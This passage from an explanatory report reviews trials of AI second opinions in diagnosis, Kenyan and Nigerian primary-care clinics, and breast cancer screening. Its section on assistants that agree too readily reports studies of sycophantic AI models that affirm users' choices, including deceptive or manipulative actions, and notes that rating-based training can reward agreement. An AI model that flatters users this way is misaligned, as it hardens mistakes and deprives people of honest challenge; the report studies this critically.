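### Setting out the differences for clinicians

The trial by Everett and colleagues tested a milder form of disagreement, also on cases with right answers. A customised version of GPT-4 assessed each case and compared its assessment with the clinician's. The comparison listed the possible diagnoses, showed whether the clinician, the AI or both had suggested each one, and summarised the evidence for and against it. Clinicians could then question the AI and revise their answers.

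Clinicians who went first answered both before and after seeing the AI's opinion. Graders marked the final diagnosis and next steps out of 4. Scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The gains totalled 102 points and the losses 13. The number of perfect scores rose from 61 to 88.

Most of the changes were therefore improvements, but this does not prove that the clinicians judged well when to defer to the AI. The AI alone scored higher than clinicians using their usual resources, so someone who deferred at random would also have gained more often than they lost. The trial also had no group of clinicians who reviewed their answers a second time without AI, and a second look alone might have produced some of the gain.

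It is also unclear how much the comparison of views contributed. In an earlier trial with the same cases, ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores, and Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to their collaborative design. But the clinicians in the later trial also had more experience with such tools, as only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

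Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did at least as well overall as those who gave their own first. However, the comparison was optional for the AI-first group, and the AI failed to display it in 10% of cases for the other group. To test whether the comparison helps, a trial would need a group that received the AI's opinion without it.

Nearly all of the clinicians said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. But among those who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they saw it.

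### Assistants that agree too readily

A sycophantic assistant fails to challenge people when it should. In half of the cases in the self-diagnosis experiment, the AI behaved this way, agreeing with whatever the participant had chosen. Participants became almost a full point more confident, even though the agreement contained no information about the illness and would have reassured them just as much if their diagnosis was wrong.

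AI can mislead professionals too. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a study of pathologists who estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When an AI's recommendation matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake.

Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Participants who dealt with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

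Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Quarrels seldom have a correct answer, so the experiments can't measure a loss of accuracy. Some participants may have been in the right, but an assistant that always takes the user's side doesn't help them find out whether they were.

The preference for agreement also affects how companies build assistants. Everett and colleagues link sycophancy to a common training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. If people rate agreement highly, the method trains the model to agree. The most accurate groups in Chiang and colleagues' study gave low ratings, which suggests that the method could also train a model to stop making useful objections.

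Sycophancy can make a second opinion less useful even when nobody wants flattery. The AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues tended to repeat clinicians' diagnoses and their planned next steps. In a sample of cases, the AI's next steps included all of the clinician's 52% of the time when it answered after the clinician, and 24% of the time when it answered first.

### When a persuasive challenger is wrong

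Training an assistant to keep its position when users disagree would reduce sycophancy, but it would do harm whenever the assistant was wrong but still convincing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI changed people's minds more than champion debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

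The table shows how an AI's persuasiveness and accuracy together affect the number of correct answers a person gains or loses by listening to it, over 100 yes-or-no questions on which the two disagree. The 46% is roughly the rate at which people switched in the self-diagnosis experiment, assuming that right and wrong objections were equally convincing. The 81% and 48% come from the confident students in Jones and colleagues' study, and the 80% is invented.

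| How often people give way | AI right in 60 disagreements | AI right in 30 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 46%, whether the AI is right or wrong | +9 | −18 |
| 80%, whether the AI is right or wrong | +16 | −32 |
| 81% when it is right, 48% when it is wrong | +29 | −9 |

Making the AI more persuasive, whether it is right or wrong, increases the gain when it is usually right and the loss when it is usually wrong. The students' ability to tell good arguments from bad ones improved accuracy more than extra persuasiveness did, and the objection rule depends on the same ability. At the students' rates, disagreement raises accuracy as long as the AI is right in more than about 37% of the disagreements.

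An AI can be accurate overall and still fall below that level, because only its accuracy when it and the human disagree counts. A specialist who is right 95% of the time will usually be right when they disagree with an AI that is right 85% of the time. The same AI could be a useful critic for a beginner.

### When disagreement improved accuracy

Disagreement helped most clearly when it brought in something that people lacked. Groups choosing a pilot had the missing facts among them, and a dissenter got them to share more. The clinicians heard from an AI that was better at the cases than they were. Chiang and colleagues' advocate had no such advantage, and its benefit was small and uncertain.

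In the experiments with self-diagnosis, team leaders and website designs, disagreement changed what people chose, how they felt or how much they revised. These experiments had no right answers to check against, so they can't show whether challenging people improves their decisions.

This favours an assistant that objects when it has evidence the person may have missed, and shows that evidence so the person can check it. An assistant told to always disagree will often argue for the wrong answer, and people who learn about that instruction may stop listening.

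All of these AI experiments used written cases or exercises, so a mistaken objection harmed nobody. Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria have since tested AI objections while treating real patients.

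## Trials of AI second opinions in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree and often have no senior colleague to ask. Since 2024 the officers have had an AI assistant, AI Consult, that comments on their patient notes. The officer has usually formed a view by then, so the comments serve as a second opinion. When AI Consult finds a serious problem, it challenges the officer's decision.

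### From a button to a background check

The first version gave feedback only when an officer pressed a button and chose the kind they wanted, such as a full review of the case or a management plan. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that officers used it in about 60% of visits. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.8% between July and September 2024, when use was still growing.

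For that safety review, physicians read the records of 1,469 visits in which officers had asked for the full review. The physicians found a safety concern in 37% of the officers' original notes, and the AI's advice helped to reduce a risk in 118 visits. In 115 visits the AI recommended something potentially harmful. Officers adopted all or part of the harmful advice in 67 of these (58%), although they changed their notes in response to the AI in only 38% of visits overall. No patient seems to have been hurt as a result.

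An earlier audit by Penda's own staff found no unsafe advice in 100 cases. At the rate in the safety review, about eight of those cases would have contained unsafe advice, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards.

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a check that runs in the background. Whenever an officer finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, and the officer can open or ignore it. A red alert is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still decides what to do.

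Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. Early versions also raised red alerts for so many gaps in patients' histories that officers would have had to work very differently to act on them all. The gaps were real, but Penda relaxed the threshold because it feared officers would start ignoring the alerts.

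### The 2025 study of patient records

Korom and colleagues studied what happened when Penda gave the new version to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had AI. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error.

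The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report. They cover the main period, from March onwards. The last column gives the reduction in the first month, when officers were getting used to the tool.

| Part of the visit | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative reduction | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
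| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

AI Consult prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 patients and one treatment error for every 14. Even so, the physicians found an error in about half of the treatment plans that officers made with its help.

These judgements are based on written records, so an officer who asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer looks the same as one who never asked. Officers with AI wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study, so better note-taking could explain some of the improvement. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where fuller notes are most likely to affect the judgements.

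The physicians also agreed with one another only slightly more than would be expected by chance. Random disagreement tends to hide real differences between groups, so it is unlikely to explain the result. When language models did the rating, they found larger reductions in treatment errors, of 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that notes written to satisfy one language model may appeal to another.

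Patients' own reports showed no clear effect from the AI. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, and fewer than four in ten answered. Of these, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had been given the medicines they wanted.

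OpenAI, whose model AI Consult uses, paid for the study, and the authors work for OpenAI, Penda or the county government.

### Getting officers to act on the alerts

Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert unresolved. It could do this for both groups because the software also checked the notes of officers without AI, but hid the results from them. In the first weeks the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference to what officers did.

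From March, Penda had respected colleagues in each clinic explain the tool, coached officers individually, and told them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with AI and stayed near 40% among the rest. The share of visits in which the first check came back red also fell from 45% to 35% for officers with AI, which suggests that they were learning to avoid common mistakes.

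OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) credits this campaign with much of the tool's success. The larger reductions in errors after February are consistent with that account but don't prove it, because Penda also repaired the software during the first month. The software had been slow and had not always displayed its alerts, and no group of officers had the repaired tool without the coaching. The difference between a 4% and a 13% reduction in treatment errors could also be due to chance, and the reduction in errors in choosing tests was no larger after the campaign than before it.

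Acting on alerts took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 minutes without it, and the difference was largest in visits where the software ran the most checks.

### The randomised trial

A trial designed to measure patients' health began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, in a paper titled *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The trial added no incentives for officers to act on the alerts.

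The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians decided whether each reported problem counted as treatment failure, without knowing which officers had access to AI.

Officers with AI again produced better records. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes from a sample of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating on each were about 1.7 times as high with AI.

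Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with AI, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a difference.

The trial also found no clear effect on the prescribing of antibiotics for fever or of malaria drugs, or on the treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons were small (only 315 patients had a high enough fever to be included), so the results neither support nor contradict the better ratings for treatment plans. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI, which cost about 4 cents per patient to run.

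### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly unfavourable to AI, while the adjusted figure of 0.77 is favourable. This can happen when patients with AI are concentrated in clinics where treatment fails more often. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
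| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

AI reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with AI because most patients in the AI group attend the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and comparing patients within each clinic avoids it.

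The real trial was unbalanced in this way. Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers, not patients, and some officers saw far more patients than others. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, while Pipeline contributed 90 with AI and 585 without. A few officers with unusually many failures could have a similar effect, and the adjustment allows for them too. The main paper gives no failure counts by clinic, so readers can't tell how much the clinic imbalance and the officers with many failures each explain.

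The adjusted figure is the better estimate, because the trial's design required the adjustment and the raw figure ignores known imbalances. But the adjustment changes the direction of the result, so the result deserves less confidence than if both figures had agreed. The paper also reports that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI. This is weaker support than it appears, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

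News reports have turned the odds ratio into a percentage. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, describes a "23% decrease" in treatment failures. That figure, 1 minus the odds ratio of 0.77, is a model's estimate of how much lower the odds of failure would be with AI for comparable patients. The trial itself recorded more failures with AI than without it, and the confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. The NPR report explains that the decrease was not statistically significant and that a benefit to patients remains unproven, but the percentage alone is misleading.

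AI Consult may still affect health. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that it could prevent as many as 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more. They call any benefit "likely to be modest", but preventing 13 would be a large improvement because there were only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients to begin with.

### How officers responded to red alerts

The trial's panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 49% definitely safe and appropriate and another 42% mostly so, about 92% in total. They rated 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and were neutral about the rest.

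Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of their responses unjustified. Officers fully followed only 195 alerts, so in at least 521 of the 716 unjustified responses they disregarded some or all of the advice, and most of that advice was sound. The officers relied too little on the advice, whereas Pakistani physicians relied too much on advice that researchers had deliberately made wrong.

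The panel may have been too harsh, since it had not seen the patients. One officer in the earlier study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Others wanted the tool to suggest drugs that were available locally. An officer who follows the useful part of an alert and ignores the rest may be using it well, as some of the critical care physicians did when they adapted an AI's sepsis plan.

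A correct alert may also concern something that won't affect the patient. Most warnings can be wrong when mistakes are rare, but mistakes were common in these clinics, at least by the standards of the physicians who read the records. In the 2025 study, they found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, 54% of those that ended with yellow and 34% of those that ended with green. The colours therefore helped predict treatment errors, but not errors in the choice of tests, which occurred in about 30% of visits whatever the colour.

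If officers read a green tick as approval, they will be wrongly reassured about a third of the treatment plans that get one. Neither Kenyan study measured whether officers checked their work less carefully after a green tick.

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer interviewed by Michigan Public, thought a four-month-old with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold until the AI tool showed a yellow alert about the baby's fast heart rate. Njeri listened to the heart, heard a murmur and referred the baby to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful.

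Two patients died during the 2025 study after visits in which the software produced red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain whose officer was in the group without AI and couldn't see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose officer had AI. The alerts recommended oxygen, but the software was still unreliable and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. Korom and colleagues report that following the alerts might have prevented both deaths. Cases like these are too rare to show up in a comparison of average error rates.

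### Nigerian plans judged by physicians who saw the patients

The Kenyan reviewers worked only from the records. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 21 community health extension workers in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, and also had a physician examine the same patients. These workers have three years of training and often treat patients alone in rural areas.

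A health worker examined each of 660 patients and wrote a plan, with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A language model then commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. Neither plan affected the patient's care. A physician examined the patient afresh, provided the treatment, and later compared the two plans without being told which was which. (In the first weeks a software error always put the original plan first, so the physicians' ratings come from the later patients only.)

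After getting the AI's advice, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. They said the AI had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients.

The physicians who had examined the patients found something wrong with 64% of the original plans. The AI's advice reduced this by 0.9 percentage points, which could be chance, and the data make a reduction of more than about 4 points unlikely. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, while tests of no clinical use became more common.

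Three academic physicians then reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients from the records alone, with two judging each case. Abaluck and colleagues had picked patients whose original plan looked harmful or whose rating had changed a lot, so these cases are not typical. But the two groups of physicians disagreed about the same plans. The table shows the change after AI advice, in percentage points.

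| | Academic physicians, from records | Physicians who saw the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plans risking short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plans risking long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Preference for the revised plan as less harmful | +25.4 | −7.1 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none of those in the second column are. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The AI's advice often led workers to do something about it, and the academic physicians valued this more than the physicians in the clinic did. Either group may have been right. The academic physicians had more training, and untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke years later. The physicians in the clinic had the advantage of having met the patients, and may have known that a patient had come about something else and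 was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

### Laboratory tests and the workers' choices

Laboratory tests provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. Abaluck and colleagues offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. They could then see whether the AI's advice led to tests for the patients who needed them. In the table, a test counts as unneeded if the patient had no relevant symptoms or the result was negative.

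| | Unneeded test, before advice | Unneeded test, after | Condition missed, before | Condition missed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 52.2% | 48.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Urinary infection | 7.1% | 10.7% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Anaemia | 8.2% | 13.4% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

The extra tests found almost nothing. Workers added 27 tests for anaemia after reading the AI's advice, and one was positive. About 11% of patients had anaemia, so testing 27 patients at random would have found about three cases. A negative test can still be useful for ruling out a disease.

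After seeing the AI's advice, workers dropped some needless malaria tests and one that would have been positive. In that case, the AI had correctly told the worker to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment. The worker instead deleted the test and kept the malaria drugs, which made the plan worse.

The workers might have improved on the AI's advice by following only the good parts. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 classify each recommendation by whether it would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. The AI made about 3.8 recommendations per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest would have done neither.

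Workers followed about 37% of the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that took it further away. Because these rates are so close, under the objection rule the AI should object only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, assuming a right objection helps as much as a wrong one harms. On laboratory tests, the AI was more likely to be wrong, since more of its recommendations led away from the physician's plan than towards it.

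The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, because a recommendation can differ from it and still be good. Physicians missed most cases of anaemia too. The laboratory results don't depend on the physician's plan, but they are no more favourable to the AI.

Part of the problem may be that the AI had only the worker's notes. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the physician's description of the patient instead, its recommendations about tests improved. It still made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the physician's plan, so better notes would help only a little.

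### From better notes to better health

In both countries, reviewers who read records saw an improvement, but the evidence was weaker for measures closer to the patient. Ratings of notes measure what a clinician wrote down. Comparing a plan with a laboratory result, or with the judgement of someone who examined the patient, is a better test of whether the decision was right. Treatment failure measures whether the patient got better, but it also depends on the illness, whether the patient took the medicine, and luck.

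One explanation is that AI improves notes more than it improves care. The Nigerian results fit this best, but those health workers had less training than Kenyan clinical officers and were writing plans that nobody would carry out. They also used a different tool, which commented on every plan instead of interrupting only for serious problems.

Care may also have improved in Kenya without making much difference to health within two weeks. About 60% of the patients in the Kenyan trial had infections or fevers, many of which clear up whatever the officer prescribes. Reviewers in the 2025 study found treatment errors in 57% of visits without AI, yet treatment failed for only 2% of patients without AI in the trial that followed. Even if errors caused every failure, fewer than one error in 25 would have led to a failure. Preventing some of these errors could therefore have only a small effect on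 failures, and treating high blood pressure would have almost no effect within two weeks.

The Kenyan trial was too small to detect such an effect. Its planners chose a sample large enough to probably detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that reduced treatment errors by 13%. The table gives the rough sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting each reduction if it were real, using a standard formula and the trial's own assumptions.

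| Reduction in treatment failures | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 50%, as the planners assumed | 7,000 |
| 23%, as the adjusted result suggests | 40,000 |
| 13%, in line with treatment errors | 135,000 |

The trial's planners aimed for 9,000 patients, partly because they expected to lose touch with some. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that a conclusive trial would need 139,000 people. Agweyu and colleagues also put the number needed at more than 100,000 for rarer events such as hospital admission and death, and they decided against extending the trial.

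Adding patients without adding officers would not be enough, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results and each additional one adds less information. If the planners estimated that similarity correctly, no number of patients seen by the same 103 officers could reliably reveal even a 23% reduction. Detecting it would take about 440 officers with 90 patients each, and Penda employs little more than 100. Having each officer work both with and without AI would be more efficient, but officers would apply what they had learned from the alerts during visits without AI.

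A smaller study could settle whether the care itself improved or only the notes. Physicians could re-examine a few hundred patients in Kenyan clinics soon after their visits, without knowing which officers had AI, and compare the care given with what they would have done. This would apply the Nigerian method to a tool that officers use to treat real patients. Testing whether better care for conditions such as high blood pressure prevents strokes would take years of follow-up, and by then clinics would probably be using a different model.

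## Studies of AI in cancer screening

Radiologists in breast screening decide thousands of times a year whether a woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, looks suspicious enough to recall her for more tests. Researchers can later count the cancers that screening found and missed. Hospitals have also tried using AI to automate this decision, collaborate on it, and challenge the radiologist's choice, so these three roles are easier to compare in breast screening than in most other work.

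### Two readers and an AI score

In the German programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the scan with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that for every 1,000 women screened, radiologists recalled about 42, of whom 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer. Most of the mammograms they read therefore show healthy breasts, and radiologists are scarce. The UK, which also uses two readers, has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026).

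Breast cancer screening misses some cancers even with two readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) cites German figures from 2011 to 2016, when screening detected only about 70% of breast cancers. Cancers found between screening rounds are called interval cancers.

An AI program can give each mammogram a score for how suspicious it looks, and a screening service can use the score in several ways:

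- It can decide how many radiologists read the scan: two, one or none.
- It can label a scan as probably normal before a radiologist reads it.
- It can trigger a warning when a radiologist has passed a scan that the AI finds highly suspicious.

An AI automates a screening case when no radiologist reads the scan. It collaborates when it labels the scan for a radiologist, and it challenges the radiologist's choice when it issues a warning. When it assigns a scan to one radiologist instead of two, it automates only the decision about how many radiologists read it.

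Three large studies have tested these uses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. The second study, PRAIM, is by Eisemann and colleagues. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes the third, a Spanish trial published in March 2026. The MASAI figures for cancers and workload below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026). The MASAI recall rates, which cover the first 80,033 women, come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

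| | MASAI | PRAIM | Spanish trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Assigns one or two readers, marks suspicious areas | Labels normal scans, warns about suspicious ones | Clears low-risk scans, supports two readers on the rest |
| Women | 105,934 | 461,818 | 31,301 |
| Design | Randomised | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Both methods applied to the same women |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 | 7.3 and 6.3 |
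| Women recalled, with AI and without | 2.2% and 2.0% | 3.7% and 3.8% | 5.5% and 4.8% |
| Reading work | 44% less | Not measured | 64% less |

### Fewer readers in the MASAI trial

MASAI's AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Since at least one radiologist still read every scan, this rule could save at most half of the readings needed when two radiologists read every scan, and it came close to that limit.

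Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman and treating them does harm. This problem is known as overdiagnosis. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. Kristina Lång, the trial's senior author, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that this rate is a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer.

The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women against 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper end of the interval, an 18% increase, is just within that margin. The trial therefore shows that screening can use far fewer readings without a large increase in interval cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces them.

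Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, a statistically significant difference, while specificity was 98.5% in both. The higher sensitivity is less reassuring than it looks, because every extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, even one that would never have caused harm. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

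Screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have turned up at the next screening round. The European panel notes that most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit. Counting the cancers in both groups at the next round would test whether the AI found them early, because if it did, fewer should be left to find in the AI group.

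Better software may not reduce interval cancers much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial AI on old scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read each of the other interval cancer scans, although some of those tumours may not have been visible yet.

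### Labels and warnings in PRAIM

The software used in PRAIM classifies a scan only when its confidence is high. Its maker, the German company Vara, set it to label about 60% of scans as normal and to allow a warning on the most suspicious 1.5%. The warning, called the safety net, appears only after the radiologist has judged the scan normal. It marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist can accept or reject the warning.

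An earlier test on past scans suggested that dividing the work this way could outperform both radiologists and AI working alone. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the average radiologist detected 87.2% of cancers, the AI alone 84.6%, and the combination 89.8%. The combination also cleared more healthy women than either did alone.

In PRAIM itself, the label and the warning had very different results. These are the counts for the 260,739 women in the AI group:

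| | Scans labelled normal | Safety-net warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 154,891 | 2,233 |
| Radiologists suspicious despite the label, or persuaded by the warning | 8,032 | 1,077 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |

The safety net accounts for most of the extra cancers detected in the AI group. The 204 cancers attributed to it come to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, and the AI group's detection rate was higher by 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would have missed these 204 cancers without the safety net, though the other radiologist might have caught some.

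Only one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, but a false alarm required little more than a second look and sometimes a discussion with colleagues, who dismissed half of the accepted warnings without recalling the woman. Radiologists rejected 1,156 warnings, and only follow-up over two to three years will show how many of those women had cancer.

The main benefit of the AI's "normal" label is probably speed. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a scan labelled normal and 30 seconds on one with no label. But scans that look normal are quicker to read anyway, and the researchers couldn't time the group without AI, so it is unknown how much time the label itself saved.

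A "normal" label could also make radiologists less watchful. The software scored the control group's scans too, but radiologists did not see the results. Among scans it would have labelled normal, they found 2.3 cancers per 10,000, compared with 1.3 when radiologists could see the label. This looks like automation bias, although radiologists who saw the label recalled slightly more of these women. There were only 45 cancers in total and the groups were not randomised, so the difference is only a reason to investigate.

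Overdiagnosis is a concern here too. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive. The remaining increase, in invasive cancers, could be due to chance.

### Why PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI

Radiologists in PRAIM decided scan by scan whether to use the AI software, and before deciding they could see in their worklist which scans were labelled normal. Some read the scans labelled normal with the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the usual program had better zoom tools. This left the control group with more of the suspicious scans.

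Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. They adjusted for which radiologists read the scans and whether the AI had labelled them normal, giving most weight to scans that could easily have gone into either group. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 in the other group, and a higher recall rate (4.4% compared with 3.8%). After adjustment, the difference in cancers was larger and the AI group had the lower recall rate.

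Several checks showed no sign of remaining bias. But a radiologist may have switched programs because of something in the image that the records don't capture, and no adjustment can correct for that. MASAI instead assigned women to AI-supported screening at random. PRAIM provides good evidence that the safety net finds cancers, because those cases can be traced individually. Its evidence on the size of the overall gain and the effect on recalls is weaker. Vara employees also coauthored the study.

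### Scans that no radiologist reads

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans labelled normal. Screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls and 57% less reading.

The AI group's radiologists found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 scans labelled normal, or about one in 7,700. This rate makes automation look safer than it should, because breast cancer is so rare that even scans picked at random would nearly all be healthy. The share of cancers missed is a better measure. Automatically clearing the scans labelled normal would have missed 20 of 1,679 cancers, or 1.2%, whereas clearing 59% of scans at random would have missed about 59%. Neither the one-in-7,700 rate nor the 1.2% includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

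The Spanish trial tested this kind of automation prospectively. Its AI cleared low-risk scans, and two radiologists with AI support read the others. Each woman's scan also went through ordinary double reading, so radiologists could still catch a cancer that the AI had missed. That protected the women, but the trial did not show what happens when a screening service relies on the AI without this backup.

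The AI method recalled about seven more women for each additional cancer it found. It found more cancers only with ordinary digital mammography. With tomosynthesis, which builds up a three-dimensional image, the numbers of cancers found and women recalled stayed about the same, but reading work still fell by 65.5%.

Recalls don't always rise with AI. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that they fell by 20.5% in Copenhagen's region, where AI is in routine use. The same paper cites a Swedish study in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. A British trial with 700,000 women is now testing AI in place of the second reader, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026).

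### Following up a disagreement with MRI

A warning prompts the radiologist to look at the same image again, but another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used MRI scans to provide new evidence. Its researchers selected women whose mammograms radiologists had judged normal but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. They randomly assigned the women who agreed to take part to have an MRI scan or not, as *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains.

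*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among women who had the MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. The trial's planned main outcome counted interval cancers, invasive tumours over 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. Because the AI had flagged every woman in the trial, the result shows that MRI helps such women, but not that AI is the best way to choose them. It also shows the value of using a better test, when one exists, if an AI's assessment conflicts with a person's.

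### Unaided colonoscopy after AI

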